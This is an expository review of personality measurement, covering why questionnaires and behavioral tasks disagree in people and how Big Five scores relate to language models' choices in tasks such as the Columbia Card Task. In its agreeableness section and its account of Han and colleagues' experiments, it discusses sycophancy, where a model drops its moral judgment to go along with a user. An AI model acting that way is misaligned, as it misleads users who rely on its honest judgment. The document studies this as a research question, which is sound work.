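Questionnaires look much more reliable than behavior partly because they also combine many items. Twenty acts with q = 0.10 have a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.69, close to the usual minimum of 0.70 for a questionnaire scale. One such act has a reliability of only 0.10.

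### How much one person varies

William Fleeson measured the variation directly in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001). Several times a day for two to three weeks, participants reported how they had just been behaving, using descriptions that correspond to the Big Five. The typical participant showed nearly every level of every trait. People who were reserved on average were sometimes very outgoing, and vice versa. Yet when Fleeson compared one part of the period with another, each person's average had hardly changed relative to other people's. How much each person varied was also stable.

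An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Anna's talkativeness averages 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Ben's averages 3.5, and each varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the variation is normally distributed, Ben will be more talkative than Anna at about one moment in three. If an observer averages fifty independent moments for each person, the chance that Ben's average is higher is less than one in a thousand.

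Fleeson therefore describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states. He and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed this into Whole Trait Theory, in which a person's goals and interpretation of the situation explain where in the distribution they are at a given moment. Mischel came to a related view, proposing with Yuichi Shoda in 1995 that the inconsistencies in a person's behavior form a stable pattern. One boy might become aggressive when other children tease him but not when an adult scolds him, while a second boy does the opposite. Their average aggression could be identical, so a trait score would not show the difference.

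Fleeson's participants rated their own behavior, so some of the stability of their averages could come from a stable self-image. But a stable self-image doesn't as easily explain why each person's ratings varied so widely, since it should make them more alike.

Some situations also limit how much personality affects behavior. Daring and cautious drivers both stop at a red light. Psychologists call such situations strong. Traits predict behavior better in weak situations, where no single course of action is obviously right. If researchers tell participants exactly what to do in a test, the participants' behavior will have little relation to any trait, however well the researchers measure that trait.

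### Why laboratory tasks and questionnaires disagree

Laboratory tasks are the easiest behavioral measures to adapt for a language model, because many are already sequences of structured choices. In people, though, they correlate only weakly with questionnaires about the same characteristic. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) collects results from meta-analyses and large studies of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. The average correlations ranged from 0 to 0.20.

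Risk preference is a useful case because one large study measured it in many ways. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin over a full day. Twenty-two were self-report scales about attitudes to risk and related tendencies such as impulsivity. Nine came from behavioral tasks, including lotteries and a game in which participants decide how far to pump up a balloon, and most of these tasks paid real money. The other eight asked how often people did risky things such as smoking, drinking or gambling.

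The task measures correlated 0.06 on average with the self-report scales. The task measures also correlated 0.08 with each other, so their weak correlation with the scales can't be due only to the self-reports. The self-report scales correlated 0.20 with each other and 0.13 with the reported frequency of risky activities, while the tasks correlated 0.03 with those activities. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference from the self-reports and activities, but it explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks.

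One explanation is poor reliability. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later, their new scores correlated with their earlier ones at an average of 0.68 for the self-report scales and 0.46 for the tasks. The correlation for the general factor was 0.85. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* covers 358 measures of risk preference and also finds that the behavioral ones are considerably less stable over time.

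The same difference appears in research on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behavior to reach long-term goals. In *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) gave a group of participants a large set of surveys and tasks twice. Survey scores had high retest reliability but task scores did not, mainly because participants differed less from one another on the tasks.

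That lack of difference is often deliberate. In the Stroop task, people name the color of the ink in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word RED appears in green. Psychologists like the task because nearly everyone shows the effect. But if everyone slows down by a similar amount, the task can't put people in a dependable order. Hedge and colleagues (2018), in *The reliability paradox*, retested seven common tasks to examine this conflict between a robust experimental effect and a reliable measure of individuals. The definition of reliability makes the conflict plain:

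reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

If people's true Stroop effects had a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the reliability would be 100/(100 + 400) = 0.20. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the same error would give a reliability of 0.80.

The correction that Koutsoumpis and colleagues used allows only for an unreliable questionnaire. With two unreliable measures, the relation becomes:

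observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The average reliabilities in the risk study were 0.68 and 0.46. The square root of their product is 0.56, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.17, and the observed 0.06 implies a true correlation of only about 0.11. This estimate is rough because it applies averages to measures that differ a lot, but Frey and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they corrected each correlation separately. The correlations rose, but the gap between tasks and self-reports remained.

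### Do better tasks close the gap?

More data per person improves reliability. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports results from more than 250 people over several days, in which reliability rose with the number of trials and some tasks seemed to need more than one session. Better statistical methods can also help. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* used a model that separates trial-by-trial noise from stable differences, and reports good to excellent retest reliability in almost all the tasks. Correlations between different tasks remained low, however, which suggests that each task reliably measures something rather narrow.

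Friedman and Banich (2019), in *Questionnaires and task-based measures assess different aspects of self-regulation*, argue that Enkavi and colleagues go too far in preferring surveys for research on individual differences, and that psychologists need both kinds of measure. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019), which analyzed the same project's data, gives this view some support. The project's 522 participants completed 22 surveys and 37 tasks, and 150 of them repeated everything within four months. When the researchers combined the task scores into five factors, the factors were more reliable than the separate scores, as Epstein would have expected.

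The combined task scores still predicted participants' life outcomes poorly, while the surveys predicted them moderately well. This is weaker evidence against the tasks than it might seem, because participants reported the outcomes themselves, which favors the surveys.

Dang and colleagues offer a second explanation, which would apply even if the measures were more reliable. Many tasks ask people to do their best, while a questionnaire asks what they usually do. They cite a study in which people high in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism described themselves as much less empathetic than others, but performed no worse on reliable tests of empathy. Apparently they could recognize feelings when asked to, but usually didn't bother. Tasks that measure ability and questionnaires about habits therefore capture different things.

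We find the second explanation more convincing for the tasks that became reliable but still did not correlate with any other measure. For many other tasks, researchers have not yet measured behavior well enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Matching the question to the behavior

Asking a narrower question can also improve prediction. Someone's general concern for her health is a weak guide to whether she will go running tomorrow, because she could look after her health in many other ways. Her answer to "I intend to go running in the park tomorrow before work" should be a much better guide. Psychologists who study attitudes call this the rule of compatibility. A measure predicts behavior best when both involve the same target, action, context and time.

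The social psychologist Icek Ajzen built the Theory of Planned Behavior on this rule. In the theory, three beliefs about a particular behavior shape a person's intention to do it. For the runner, these are her attitude (whether running tomorrow would be good), the subjective norm (whether people who matter to her think she should) and her perceived behavioral control (whether she believes she can). She then acts on her intention unless something outside her control prevents it. The theory concerns deliberate choices, so it is less suited to habits or to reactions people do not notice in themselves.

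*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models. It cites meta-analyses of human studies in which intention correlates about 0.47 with behavior, and says the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior is usually no higher than about 0.20. Intention therefore accounts for about 22% of the variation in behavior, and a broad trait usually for at most about 4%.

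The comparison somewhat understates how well traits predict behavior. An intention to run tomorrow concerns one act in the near future and doesn't help predict whether the same person will finish a report or arrive on time, while conscientiousness should have some bearing on all three. Much of the difference disappears when a trait is compared with many acts instead of one. In the worked example above, a trait that correlated only 0.15 with each act correlated 0.39 with the average of twenty, not far below 0.47. Researchers should therefore match the breadth of the behavior to the breadth of the measure. Facets are narrower than traits but broader than intentions, which may be why assertiveness is related to expressing anger when the rest of extraversion is not.

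### What to expect of a language model

The human results suggest that a model's trait score would have a correlation of perhaps 0.10 to 0.20 with a single well-chosen behavior, and that the figure could be close to zero for a laboratory task. Suppose a developer gives her model a Big Five questionnaire and one gambling game, and finds a correlation of 0.05. This is roughly what Frey and colleagues found between self-reports and tasks in people, so she can't conclude that the model's self-description is uninformative. With about twenty varied behaviors, she should expect a correlation nearer 0.40, provided each behavior is related to the trait in people.

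To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 350 independent respondents. For a correlation of 0.39, about 50 are enough. With only four trained versions of a model, the correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant, so even a correlation of 0.73 could easily be chance.

Testing a model in twenty different situations would be more informative about a broad trait than running one prompt twenty times. Repetition reduces the effect of random variation between replies, but if the model gives nearly the same reply each time, q is close to 1 and the average is hardly better than a single reply.

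The human figures can also be too low a standard. They describe ordinary people, most of whom are near the middle of each trait, whereas a developer can train or prompt versions at the extremes. If the relation is a straight line and the scatter around it stays the same, spreading the trait scores u times as widely changes a correlation r to

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If trait scores have three times the usual spread, a correlation of 0.15 becomes 0.41 and one of 0.39 becomes 0.79. A correlation of 0.15 across very reserved and very outgoing versions of a model would therefore indicate a weaker relation than the same correlation in people.

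Laboratory tasks may be more useful when the developer compares one model before and after training. Psychologists designed many of these tasks to detect the effect of a manipulation, and Dang and colleagues note that tasks that rank people badly can still detect changes within a person. In one study they cite, momentary changes in a person's performance on an impulse-control task predicted snacking in the next hour, but differences between people on the task did not. Training is also a manipulation, so a task that is useless for ranking a thousand simulated characters might still show whether training changed the model's choices.

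Traits predict single behaviors only weakly, but this does not explain every negative result. The human evidence gives no reason to expect a model's extraversion score to rise sharply while a varied set of twenty extraverted behaviors, measured reliably, does not change at all. That result would count against the claim that the model has become extraverted in anything but its self-description.

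## Which of these behaviors can a text-only model show?

A developer who looks for twenty varied behaviors will have to leave out many of the human ones, because a text-only model can only read and write text. It can swear, thank someone or write at length, but it can't go out to socialize or keep a desk tidy.

Questionnaire writers have the same difficulty. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes a questionnaire for conversational agents made mostly of new items, because many existing ones, such as "keeps things neat and tidy", do not apply to machines. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories describe language models appropriately. The original human items did not meet its standard, though items adapted for models could.

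Rewriting a questionnaire item for a text-only model is easier than replacing a human behavior. Changing "keeps things neat" to "keeps its answers well organized" takes a minute. A behavioral task also needs a situation in which models high and low in the trait would act differently, and for much the same reasons as people would.

### Four groups of behavior

A model can perform some behaviors entirely in text. It can write a long reply, ask a question, check its own work for errors or blame someone, and a program or a reader can count how often it does so. All the word-count findings for people also concern behaviors of this kind, although these findings are among the weakest.

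Other behaviors have a close analogue that keeps only part of the human situation. Someone who promises to water a neighbor's plants has to remember for a week and give up some time. A model can agree at the start of a long task to log every change it makes, then keep logging or stop. It gives up no free time, but it can still break the promise when that would be easier. If a reminder appeared at every step, the task would only measure whether the model obeys the latest instruction.

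A model's behavior can be a close analogue of a human behavior without looking like it. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) draws on the psychologist David Funder's view that the same action can serve different functions in different situations, and that different actions can express the same tendency. For example, comforting one person and compromising with another can both be agreeable. By the same reasoning, a long reply isn't necessarily sociable if the user wanted a full report.

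A model can only describe or role-play some other behaviors, such as going to parties. It may say that it would love to come on Friday, but it can't attend. Planning a party, which was linked to both extraversion and agreeableness in people, is a mixed case. A model can write the invitation and work out the budget, but it has no guests of its own.

Many situational judgment tests involve behaviors that a text-only model can't show, such as going to parties. Zhang and colleagues use one called TRAIT, in which a user describes a situation and asks the model for advice. The options reflect high or low levels of a trait, and the score is the share of high-trait options among the valid answers. A model that tells a shy user to go to a party has shown only what it recommends, since a very reserved counselor might give the same advice. If a developer wants to know what advice her model gives, however,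 the test measures that directly, because giving advice is something a text-only model can do.

Finally, some behaviors have no counterpart in a text-only model. A chat model starts work when a request arrives, so it can't be punctual or late. It doesn't sleep, and it has no heart rate that could rise with anxiety. It also can't eat more, stay indoors or sing in the shower, which are some of the odder human correlates. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concludes that models cannot respond appropriately to questionnaire items about physiological experience. Models usually pick a number anyway, so a trait score can include answers that no behavior could confirm.

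Which behaviors a model can show depends partly on the tools it has. A model with a calendar and permission to run for several days could miss a deadline. The test would then cover the scheduling software as well as the model, and either could cause a late report.

### Extraversion

Reply length is the easiest measure of extraversion, but a poor one. Extraverted people talked more in recorded conversation, but their writing was hardly longer than other people's. A model's long replies could also come from training, because developers train chat models partly on ratings of their answers. If the raters prefer longer answers, the model will learn to write more for everybody.

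Some evidence suggests that verbosity is a separate characteristic from the Big Five traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) analyzes models' answers to 240 self-description items and finds five factors, one of which is verbosity. None of the five had a statistically reliable correlation with a Big Five trait, but the largest correlation was 0.53, and 25 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The verbosity factor also replicated poorly when the researchers left out OpenAI's four models.

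A better task would let the model stay silent. The model could join three scripted participants who are planning a weekend trip, and choose to write something or pass after each of their messages. Its score would be the share of messages after which it writes, so writing after 14 out of 20 would give 0.70. A separate count of how often it returns to a suggestion that the others ignored would come closer to measuring assertiveness. Because the other participants follow a script, every version of the model would get nearly the same opportunities.

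This is a close analogue, since the model loses nothing by speaking up and may have no interest in company. Chat training could still explain the behavior instead. A model that has learned to answer every message may never pass, and then all versions would score near 1.00 and the task couldn't distinguish them. The model might also speak because it noticed a mistake in the plan, which would indicate competence or thoroughness.

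If the developer still wants to use length, she can compare chat length with length in a task where extraversion shouldn't matter. Suppose training doubles her model's chat messages from 60 to 120 words. If its legal summaries also double, from 200 to 400 words, the ratio of the two growth factors is 1, and the training has probably made everything longer. If the summaries grow only from 200 to 220 words, the ratio is 1.8, which would fit extraversion much better, although training on chatty examples could also produce it.

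### Conscientiousness

Rule-following is easy to score by giving a model ten formatting rules and counting how many it follows, but the count largely reflects instruction-following skill, which developers train for directly. A small model may exceed a word limit because it can't keep track of the word count, even if its questionnaire answers suggest that it is careful. The Big Five Inventory also has no items about obeying rules, so there is little reason to expect its conscientiousness score to predict how many rules a model follows.

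The inventory includes items about doing a thorough job and persevering until a task is finished. The best candidate is therefore keeping a promise through long, dull work. For example, the model could agree to write a running total after every tenth line while checking 200 lines of expenses. Nobody mentions the totals again, and the score is the share of the 20 totals that it writes.

A model might miss totals because it can't produce them, so the researcher should repeat the task with a reminder at each of the 20 points and divide the number of totals written without reminders by the number written with them. A model that writes 12 totals without reminders and 18 with them gets 0.67. One that writes 12 both times gets 1.00, since reminders don't help it and its omissions probably come from inability. Asking each model at the end what it promised would also show whether it had lost track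 of the promise. Even then, a high ratio might only mean that the model is good at applying an old instruction in a long text.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, use a different task, which they call honesty. The model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees the question and its answer again and gives a second rating. Half of the questions contain invented entities, so a model should not be confident about them. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two confidence ratings. They expect conscientious respondents to do better on both scores, based on their review of human research.

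A model can easily appear conscientious in this task because it knows more. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that always claims complete certainty and is right 95% of the time scores 0.05, while one that is right half the time and always reports a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The second model gets a much worse score even though its stated confidence exactly matches its accuracy. The comparison between two ratings is also flawed, since a model that gives everything an 8 is perfectly consistent.

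### Agreeableness

Economic games are the best basis for a test of agreeableness because helping another player requires a sacrifice. Two agents could each receive ten problems and ten turns, and earn points only for solving their own problems. One agent follows a script in which it gets stuck but doesn't ask for help. The other is the model being tested, and its score is the share of its turns that it spends on the scripted agent's problems, so three turns out of ten would give 0.30.

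The points have value to a model only in the sense that it has been working toward them, so giving them up to help another agent is at best a close analogue of generosity. The main rival explanation is that developers train chat models to assist whoever is present, and a model may help the other agent out of the same habit. Leaving out any request for help reduces this problem but does not remove it.

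Helpfulness is also hard to separate from agreeableness in models' self-descriptions. The broadest factor in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* resembles a general "good assistant" and includes items written for 11 of the instrument's 12 dimensions. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the five traits merged into one in the answers of 244 models, and comparisons of models before and after instruction training suggested that the training shifts scores toward socially desirable traits. A high agreeableness score may therefore mainly reflect this training.

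Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, is a second rival, and some tests use the same behavior to measure both it and agreeableness. Han and colleagues give a model a moral dilemma and ask for a yes or no. They then repeat the dilemma after a message from a user who favors the opposite answer and says only that it seems more ethical. The score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model switches its answer. They expect agreeable people to give way more often, so they also treat switching as a sign of agreeableness.

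A model might also switch because it was almost equally likely to give either answer at first. A researcher can account for this by repeating the dilemmas without including anyone's opinion. If a model switches 30% of the time after disagreement and 12% of the time without it, only the difference of 18 percentage points can be attributed to the disagreement. Earlier parts of the conversation also affect switching. Kocielnik and colleagues report that three models almost never switched or switched most of the time, depending on whether a questionnaire about independent judgment came first.

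A task involving a conflict between the user and someone absent would better separate agreeableness from sycophancy. For example, a user could complain furiously about a colleague's small mistake and ask if the complaint is fair. A sycophantic model should side with the user, whereas an agreeable one should express some sympathy for the colleague. The score would be the share of complaints in which the model presents the colleague's side. Helpfulness training could still explain a high score if it also rewarded fairness to other people.

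### Openness

A text-only model can fully perform creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, but the number and quality of its ideas depend heavily on its ability. Their variety also depends on sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Raising the temperature can make the same model look more original.

Preference is a better thing to test, because the inventory has items about preferring routine work as well as about having new ideas. A researcher could offer the model fifty pairs of essay subjects, one familiar and one unusual, and tell it that the reader has no preference. For each pair, the model chooses a subject and writes the essay. Its score is the share of unusual subjects it chooses, so 35 out of 50 would give 0.70. The researcher should vary the order of the two subjects in case the model favors whichever comes first.

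Ability is the main alternative to personality as an explanation for a model's choice of essay subject. A strong model may choose medieval drainage over a summer vacation because it can write well about both, while a weak one may choose the vacation because it can't. Researchers can reduce this problem by first having the model write about both subjects, then offering it only pairs on which it writes equally well. The choice might also reflect a learned guess about what impresses readers, which researchers could not detect from the essay alone.

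Han and colleagues also expect openness to go with less stereotyping, which they test with a text version of the Implicit Association Test. They give the model a list of words such as "peace" and "violence" and ask it to write the name of one of two social groups next to each. The score runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. The human test relies on how quickly people sort words, which is hard to control. The text version records only which group the model pairs with each word, so training against stereotypes could produce a score near 0 whether or not the model is otherwise open.

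### Neuroticism

Models can easily produce words linked to neuroticism. A researcher could give a model a series of problems, repeatedly tell it that its answers are wrong, and measure the percentage of anxiety words in its replies. The score would be that percentage minus the percentage after neutral feedback.

Worry takes up people's attention and can keep them awake. A model may write that it is terrified and then solve the next equation as well as before, with no known impairment to show whether the sentence expressed anything. The model may be copying the user's tone or playing the part of someone under pressure. A low count of such statements is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues found that instruction-trained models describe themselves as less neurotic than the same models before that training, which may also explain the calm tone of their replies.

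A more informative task would measure whether the criticism changes what the model does next. After the criticism, the model could get new problems of the same difficulty and unlimited chances to recheck each answer before submitting it. The score would be how many more times it rechecks than after neutral feedback. This is a close analogue of worry, because the model keeps going back to something it could leave alone. Checking more can also be a sensible response to being told of an error, so the criticism should be about something irrelevant to the new problems, such as the model's spelling.

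Even then, neuroticism would be harder to test than the other traits, because many of its human signs are physical and the most informative ones left in text are words that a model can produce on demand.

### The Columbia Card Task

One of the most common tasks for models measures risk-taking, which no single Big Five trait covers. In the Columbia Card Task, a person sees 32 face-down cards and knows how many are bad. Each good card adds points, while a bad card takes points away and ends the round. *Centaur* (2024) includes data from 1,368 people who played 84 rounds each, with 1 to 28 bad cards per round. They turned the cards one at a time and could stop whenever they liked.

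Models usually get a version of the card task in which they state in advance how many cards they would turn over. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this version because it matches how a model commits to an answer. This version leaves out the moment when a person watches the winnings grow and has to decide whether to stop. The model also risks only hypothetical points, so the task is an analogue of risk-taking.

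Han and colleagues give the model the number of good and bad cards, their values and the rule that a bad card ends the game. The prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to maximize total points." The model must reply with a single number from 0 to 32, and a higher number counts as more risk-taking.

Suppose there is one bad card, each good card is worth 10 points, and the bad card costs 250. A model that chooses k cards avoids the bad one with probability (32 − k)/32 and then wins 10k points. Otherwise, the bad card turns up in some position j, each with probability 1/32, and the model ends with the 10(j − 1) points it had already won, minus 250. Adding these possibilities gives:

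expected score = [10k(32 − k) + 5k(k − 1) − 250k] / 32 = (65k − 5k²) / 32

| Cards chosen | Chance of the bad card | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 4.7 |
| 6 | 19% | 6.6 |
| 7 | 22% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 31% | 4.7 |
| 13 | 41% | 0 |
| 16 | 50% | -7.5 |
| 32 | 100% | -95 |

The best choice is 6 or 7 cards. After six good cards, 25 good ones and the bad one remain. The 25 possible gains of 10 points balance the possible loss of 250, so the seventh card gains nothing on average and the eighth loses points. A capable model that follows the instruction should therefore answer 6 or 7 whatever its attitude to risk. A model that answers 20 may be risk-seeking, or it may have miscalculated.

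The average number of cards also depends on the values the researcher chose. If the bad card loses the player 100 points instead of 250, the best number rises to 21 or 22. A model that calculates perfectly would appear cautious when the loss is 250 points and daring when it is 100.

A small change in the rules also changes the best number of cards to turn over. The calculation above assumes that the player keeps earlier gains after hitting a loss card, which Han and colleagues' wording suggests but doesn't state. In one prompt used by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, a loss card wipes out all gains for the round. The expected score then becomes (70k − 10k²)/32, and the best choice is 3 or 4 cards. A model that turns over three cards is therefore playing optimally under this rule, but would be cautious under the earlier one.

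Models can come close to the best strategy when a task states the odds, according to *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025). The paper uses the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which participants know the possible gains and losses before they bet. Several models matched or beat people's total scores and came closer than people did to maximizing expected utility. DeepSeek and one of the GPT models bet around 90% at every level of the odds. The paper interprets this as a strong tendency to take risks. But if the odds favor an outcome, betting more on it always raises the expected number of points, so a model could make the same large bets by calculating expected points.

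*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) takes the opposite view. It compares 100 people with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on three risk tasks, and sorts their decisions into five categories from most cautious to most aggressive. Consistency alone doesn't establish a risk attitude, because a model that solved every task correctly would also be consistent. It would be good evidence of one if a model kept departing from the best choice in the same direction.

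A modified card task can separate these possibilities. The score should be the number of cards chosen minus the best number, averaged over rounds with different values. The prompt should leave out the goal of maximizing points, and a separate prompt should ask the model to calculate the best choice. In the example, 3 and 10 cards have the same expected score but very different chances of a loss. If a model can work out that 6 or 7 is best but still tends to choose 10, the reason is probably not bad arithmetic.

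A model can also choose larger numbers without being more inclined to take risks. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues steered models toward risk using signals derived from instructions that included "Flip as many cards as possible". When they removed surface cues from these signals, 32% of the effect on the models' choices remained, and cues about quantity accounted for most of the loss. Much of what looked like risk-taking was apparently a push toward larger numbers.

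The models also took the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a balloon earns money, but the money is lost if the balloon bursts. The model doesn't know when the balloon will burst, so it can't calculate the best answer from the prompt alone, which is an advantage over the card task. But models rarely replied with just a number of pumps. The permitted answers received only about 4% of the probability, compared with 98% in the card task, so the score is based on answers the models would seldom give.

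Even a real preference for risk wouldn't identify a single trait. Han and colleagues expect risk-taking to rise with extraversion and openness and to fall with conscientiousness and agreeableness, and they are unsure how it relates to neuroticism. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues pair the same card task with openness and low neuroticism. In people, gambling tasks hardly correlate even with self-reports about risk, so the card task is weak evidence for any of the five traits.

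The table gives the main tasks for each trait, along with some human behaviors that a text-only model cannot perform.

| Trait | Task or behavior | Group | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Length of chat replies | Performed in text | Training that rewards long answers |
| Extraversion | Speaking or passing in a group chat | Close analogue | Habit of answering every message |
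| Extraversion | Going to parties | Described or role-played | Knowing what extraverts would say |
| Conscientiousness | Following formatting rules | Performed in text | Instruction-following skill |
| Conscientiousness | Keeping a promise through a long task | Close analogue | Skill with old instructions in long texts |
| Conscientiousness | Matching confidence to accuracy | Performed in text | Knowing more of the answers |
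| Conscientiousness | Punctuality | No counterpart | Nothing to score |
| Agreeableness | Giving up turns to help another agent | Close analogue | Trained helpfulness |
| Agreeableness | Switching to the user's answer | Performed in text | Sycophancy |
| Openness | Listing original ideas | Performed in text | Ability and sampling temperature |
| Openness | Choosing unusual essay subjects | Performed in text | Ability to write about them |
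| Neuroticism | Anxiety words after criticism | Performed in text | Copied tone or role-play, with no known cost |
| Neuroticism | Needless rechecking after criticism | Close analogue | Sensible response to feedback |
| Neuroticism | Poor sleep, bodily anxiety | No counterpart | Nothing to score |
| Several traits | Columbia Card Task | Close analogue | Arithmetic |

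## Do models' questionnaire scores predict their choices in psychological tasks?

Researchers have given some of these tasks to models that also answered personality questionnaires. In the best-known result, Han and colleagues found that the models' questionnaire scores hardly agreed with their choices in the tasks. Later work suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires and from how researchers compare them with behavior.

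### Big Five scores and five measures of behavior

Han and colleagues tested 12 models trained to follow instructions. Six were small LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The six larger ones included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire. It also did the card task, the word-pairing test of stereotyping, the confidence questions and the moral dilemmas. These four tasks gave five behavioral scores, because the confidence questions were scored separately for overconfidence and inconsistency.

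The researchers ran everything 27 times on each model, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts (general instructions placed before a conversation) and three sampling temperatures. The system prompts hardly differed. One was empty, and the other two were "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions".

For each model and task, the researchers used regression to estimate whether runs with a higher trait score also had a higher behavioral score. They then checked whether each coefficient had the sign they expected from research on people. If a model's answers had nothing to do with its choices, the signs would match about half the time.

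About 24% of the coefficients were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the expected sign. The match rate ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness and was not reliably above chance for any trait. The percentages for each trait are consistent with 84 significant coefficients out of 350, 44 of them with the expected sign.

Chance alone should make only about 5% of the coefficients significant, but 24% were. Each model's answers and choices may really be related, but in a direction that varies from model to model. Alternatively, the tests may have treated the repeated runs as more independent than they were, which would produce too many significant results with random signs. The even split between expected and unexpected signs fits both explanations.

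Larger models did somewhat better. The match rate was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller LLaMA and Qwen models. Only the largest Qwen model's rate was clearly above chance. If the 12 results were independent, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would look this good by luck, so the possible effect of size needs testing in other models.

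Combining small and large models can hide opposite results. The coefficient relating agreeableness to switching to the user's answer was -10.5 among the small models and 6.6 among the large ones, both significant, but across all 12 models it was 0.9 and not significant. Either the relation reverses as models get larger, or these estimates are much less certain than the significance tests imply.

### Did the researchers expect the right signs?

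A match rate of 52% is informative only if the expected signs are correct for people. Han and colleagues list the human research behind each sign in an appendix, but some of it is much more relevant than the rest.

The sources most directly support the links between the Big Five traits and two behaviors, risk-taking and overconfidence. *Personality and Domain-Specific Risk Taking* and *Overconfidence and the Big Five* at least cover the right traits and roughly the right behavior, although the direction of the correlations between traits and risk-taking may not be the same in a gambling task.

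The expected direction of the link between neuroticism and stereotyping rests partly on a paper about stereotype threat, which is how worrying about confirming a stereotype about their own group affects people's performance. The word-pairing test instead measures whether a model applies stereotypes to others.

The evidence linking agreeableness to sycophancy is also indirect. The appendix cites research on ingratiation and impression management, including two papers about job interviews. An applicant may agree with an interviewer to get the job while privately keeping the same opinion, whereas a model in the dilemma task gives up a moral judgment because one user prefers the opposite answer. Elsewhere, the researchers support the link with a paper on agreeableness and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think or feel, but a person can understand an opinion without adopting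 it. Agreeable people plausibly give way more often, but these sources are about other behaviors.

Some of the expected signs are also stated more definitely than the evidence in the appendix justifies. For example, according to the appendix, extraversion may help people monitor their own thinking "when tempered by reflection", but the analysis uses the unconditional prediction that extraverted respondents will be more consistent.

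Doubtful signs alone are unlikely to explain the overall result. If models behaved exactly like people and a quarter of the expected signs were wrong, precise estimates would still match the expected signs 75% of the time. The rate would fall to 50% only if half of the expected signs were wrong. The doubts matter more for conclusions about a single pair, such as agreeableness and sycophancy, which Han and colleagues chose for a further experiment.

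That experiment used prompts that told the models to be agreeable, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Logistic regression then measured how well each score distinguished results produced with the agreeable prompt from those produced with the ordinary one. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficient β was about 3.95, so each standard deviation increase in the score multiplied the odds that the result came from the agreeable prompt by e^3.95, or about 52. For the rate of switching answers, β was 0.03, so the odds rose by only 3% per standard deviation.

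The researchers tried three wordings of the prompt. The coefficient for self-report was always between 3.6 and 4.4, while the coefficient for switching ranged from -0.05 to 0.32 and was sometimes significant. Even 0.32 corresponds to only a 38% increase in the odds per standard deviation. In a similar experiment, a "disciplined" character raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on the card task.

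The prompt clearly changed the models' self-descriptions far more than how often they switched their moral judgments. But the prompt almost names the trait that the questionnaire measures, and a compassionate character has no obvious reason to abandon a moral judgment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that self-reports can change without a change in this behavior, but weaker evidence that the prompt failed to make the models behave agreeably. A summary of the version that Han and colleagues presented at a 2026 machine learning conference keeps the main conclusions and describes such prompts as affecting behavior much less than self-description.

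### Asking about the exact behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that the Big Five were too broad to predict behavior in a single task. They gave 11 models both the Big Five Inventory and questions about the behavior in the coming task, based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and LLaMA 4 Maverick.

The new questions were about a policy for the task, such as avoiding losses in the card game. A model rated, for example, whether it intended to follow the policy and whether it thought the policy was good. Each task had two policies, which were opposites in three of the four tasks. Testing both policies with 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt gave 54 observations per model and task. The behavioral score measured how closely the model's choices followed the policy in the questions. At first, the questionnaire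 and the task were part of the same conversation, but the model received no instruction to be consistent.

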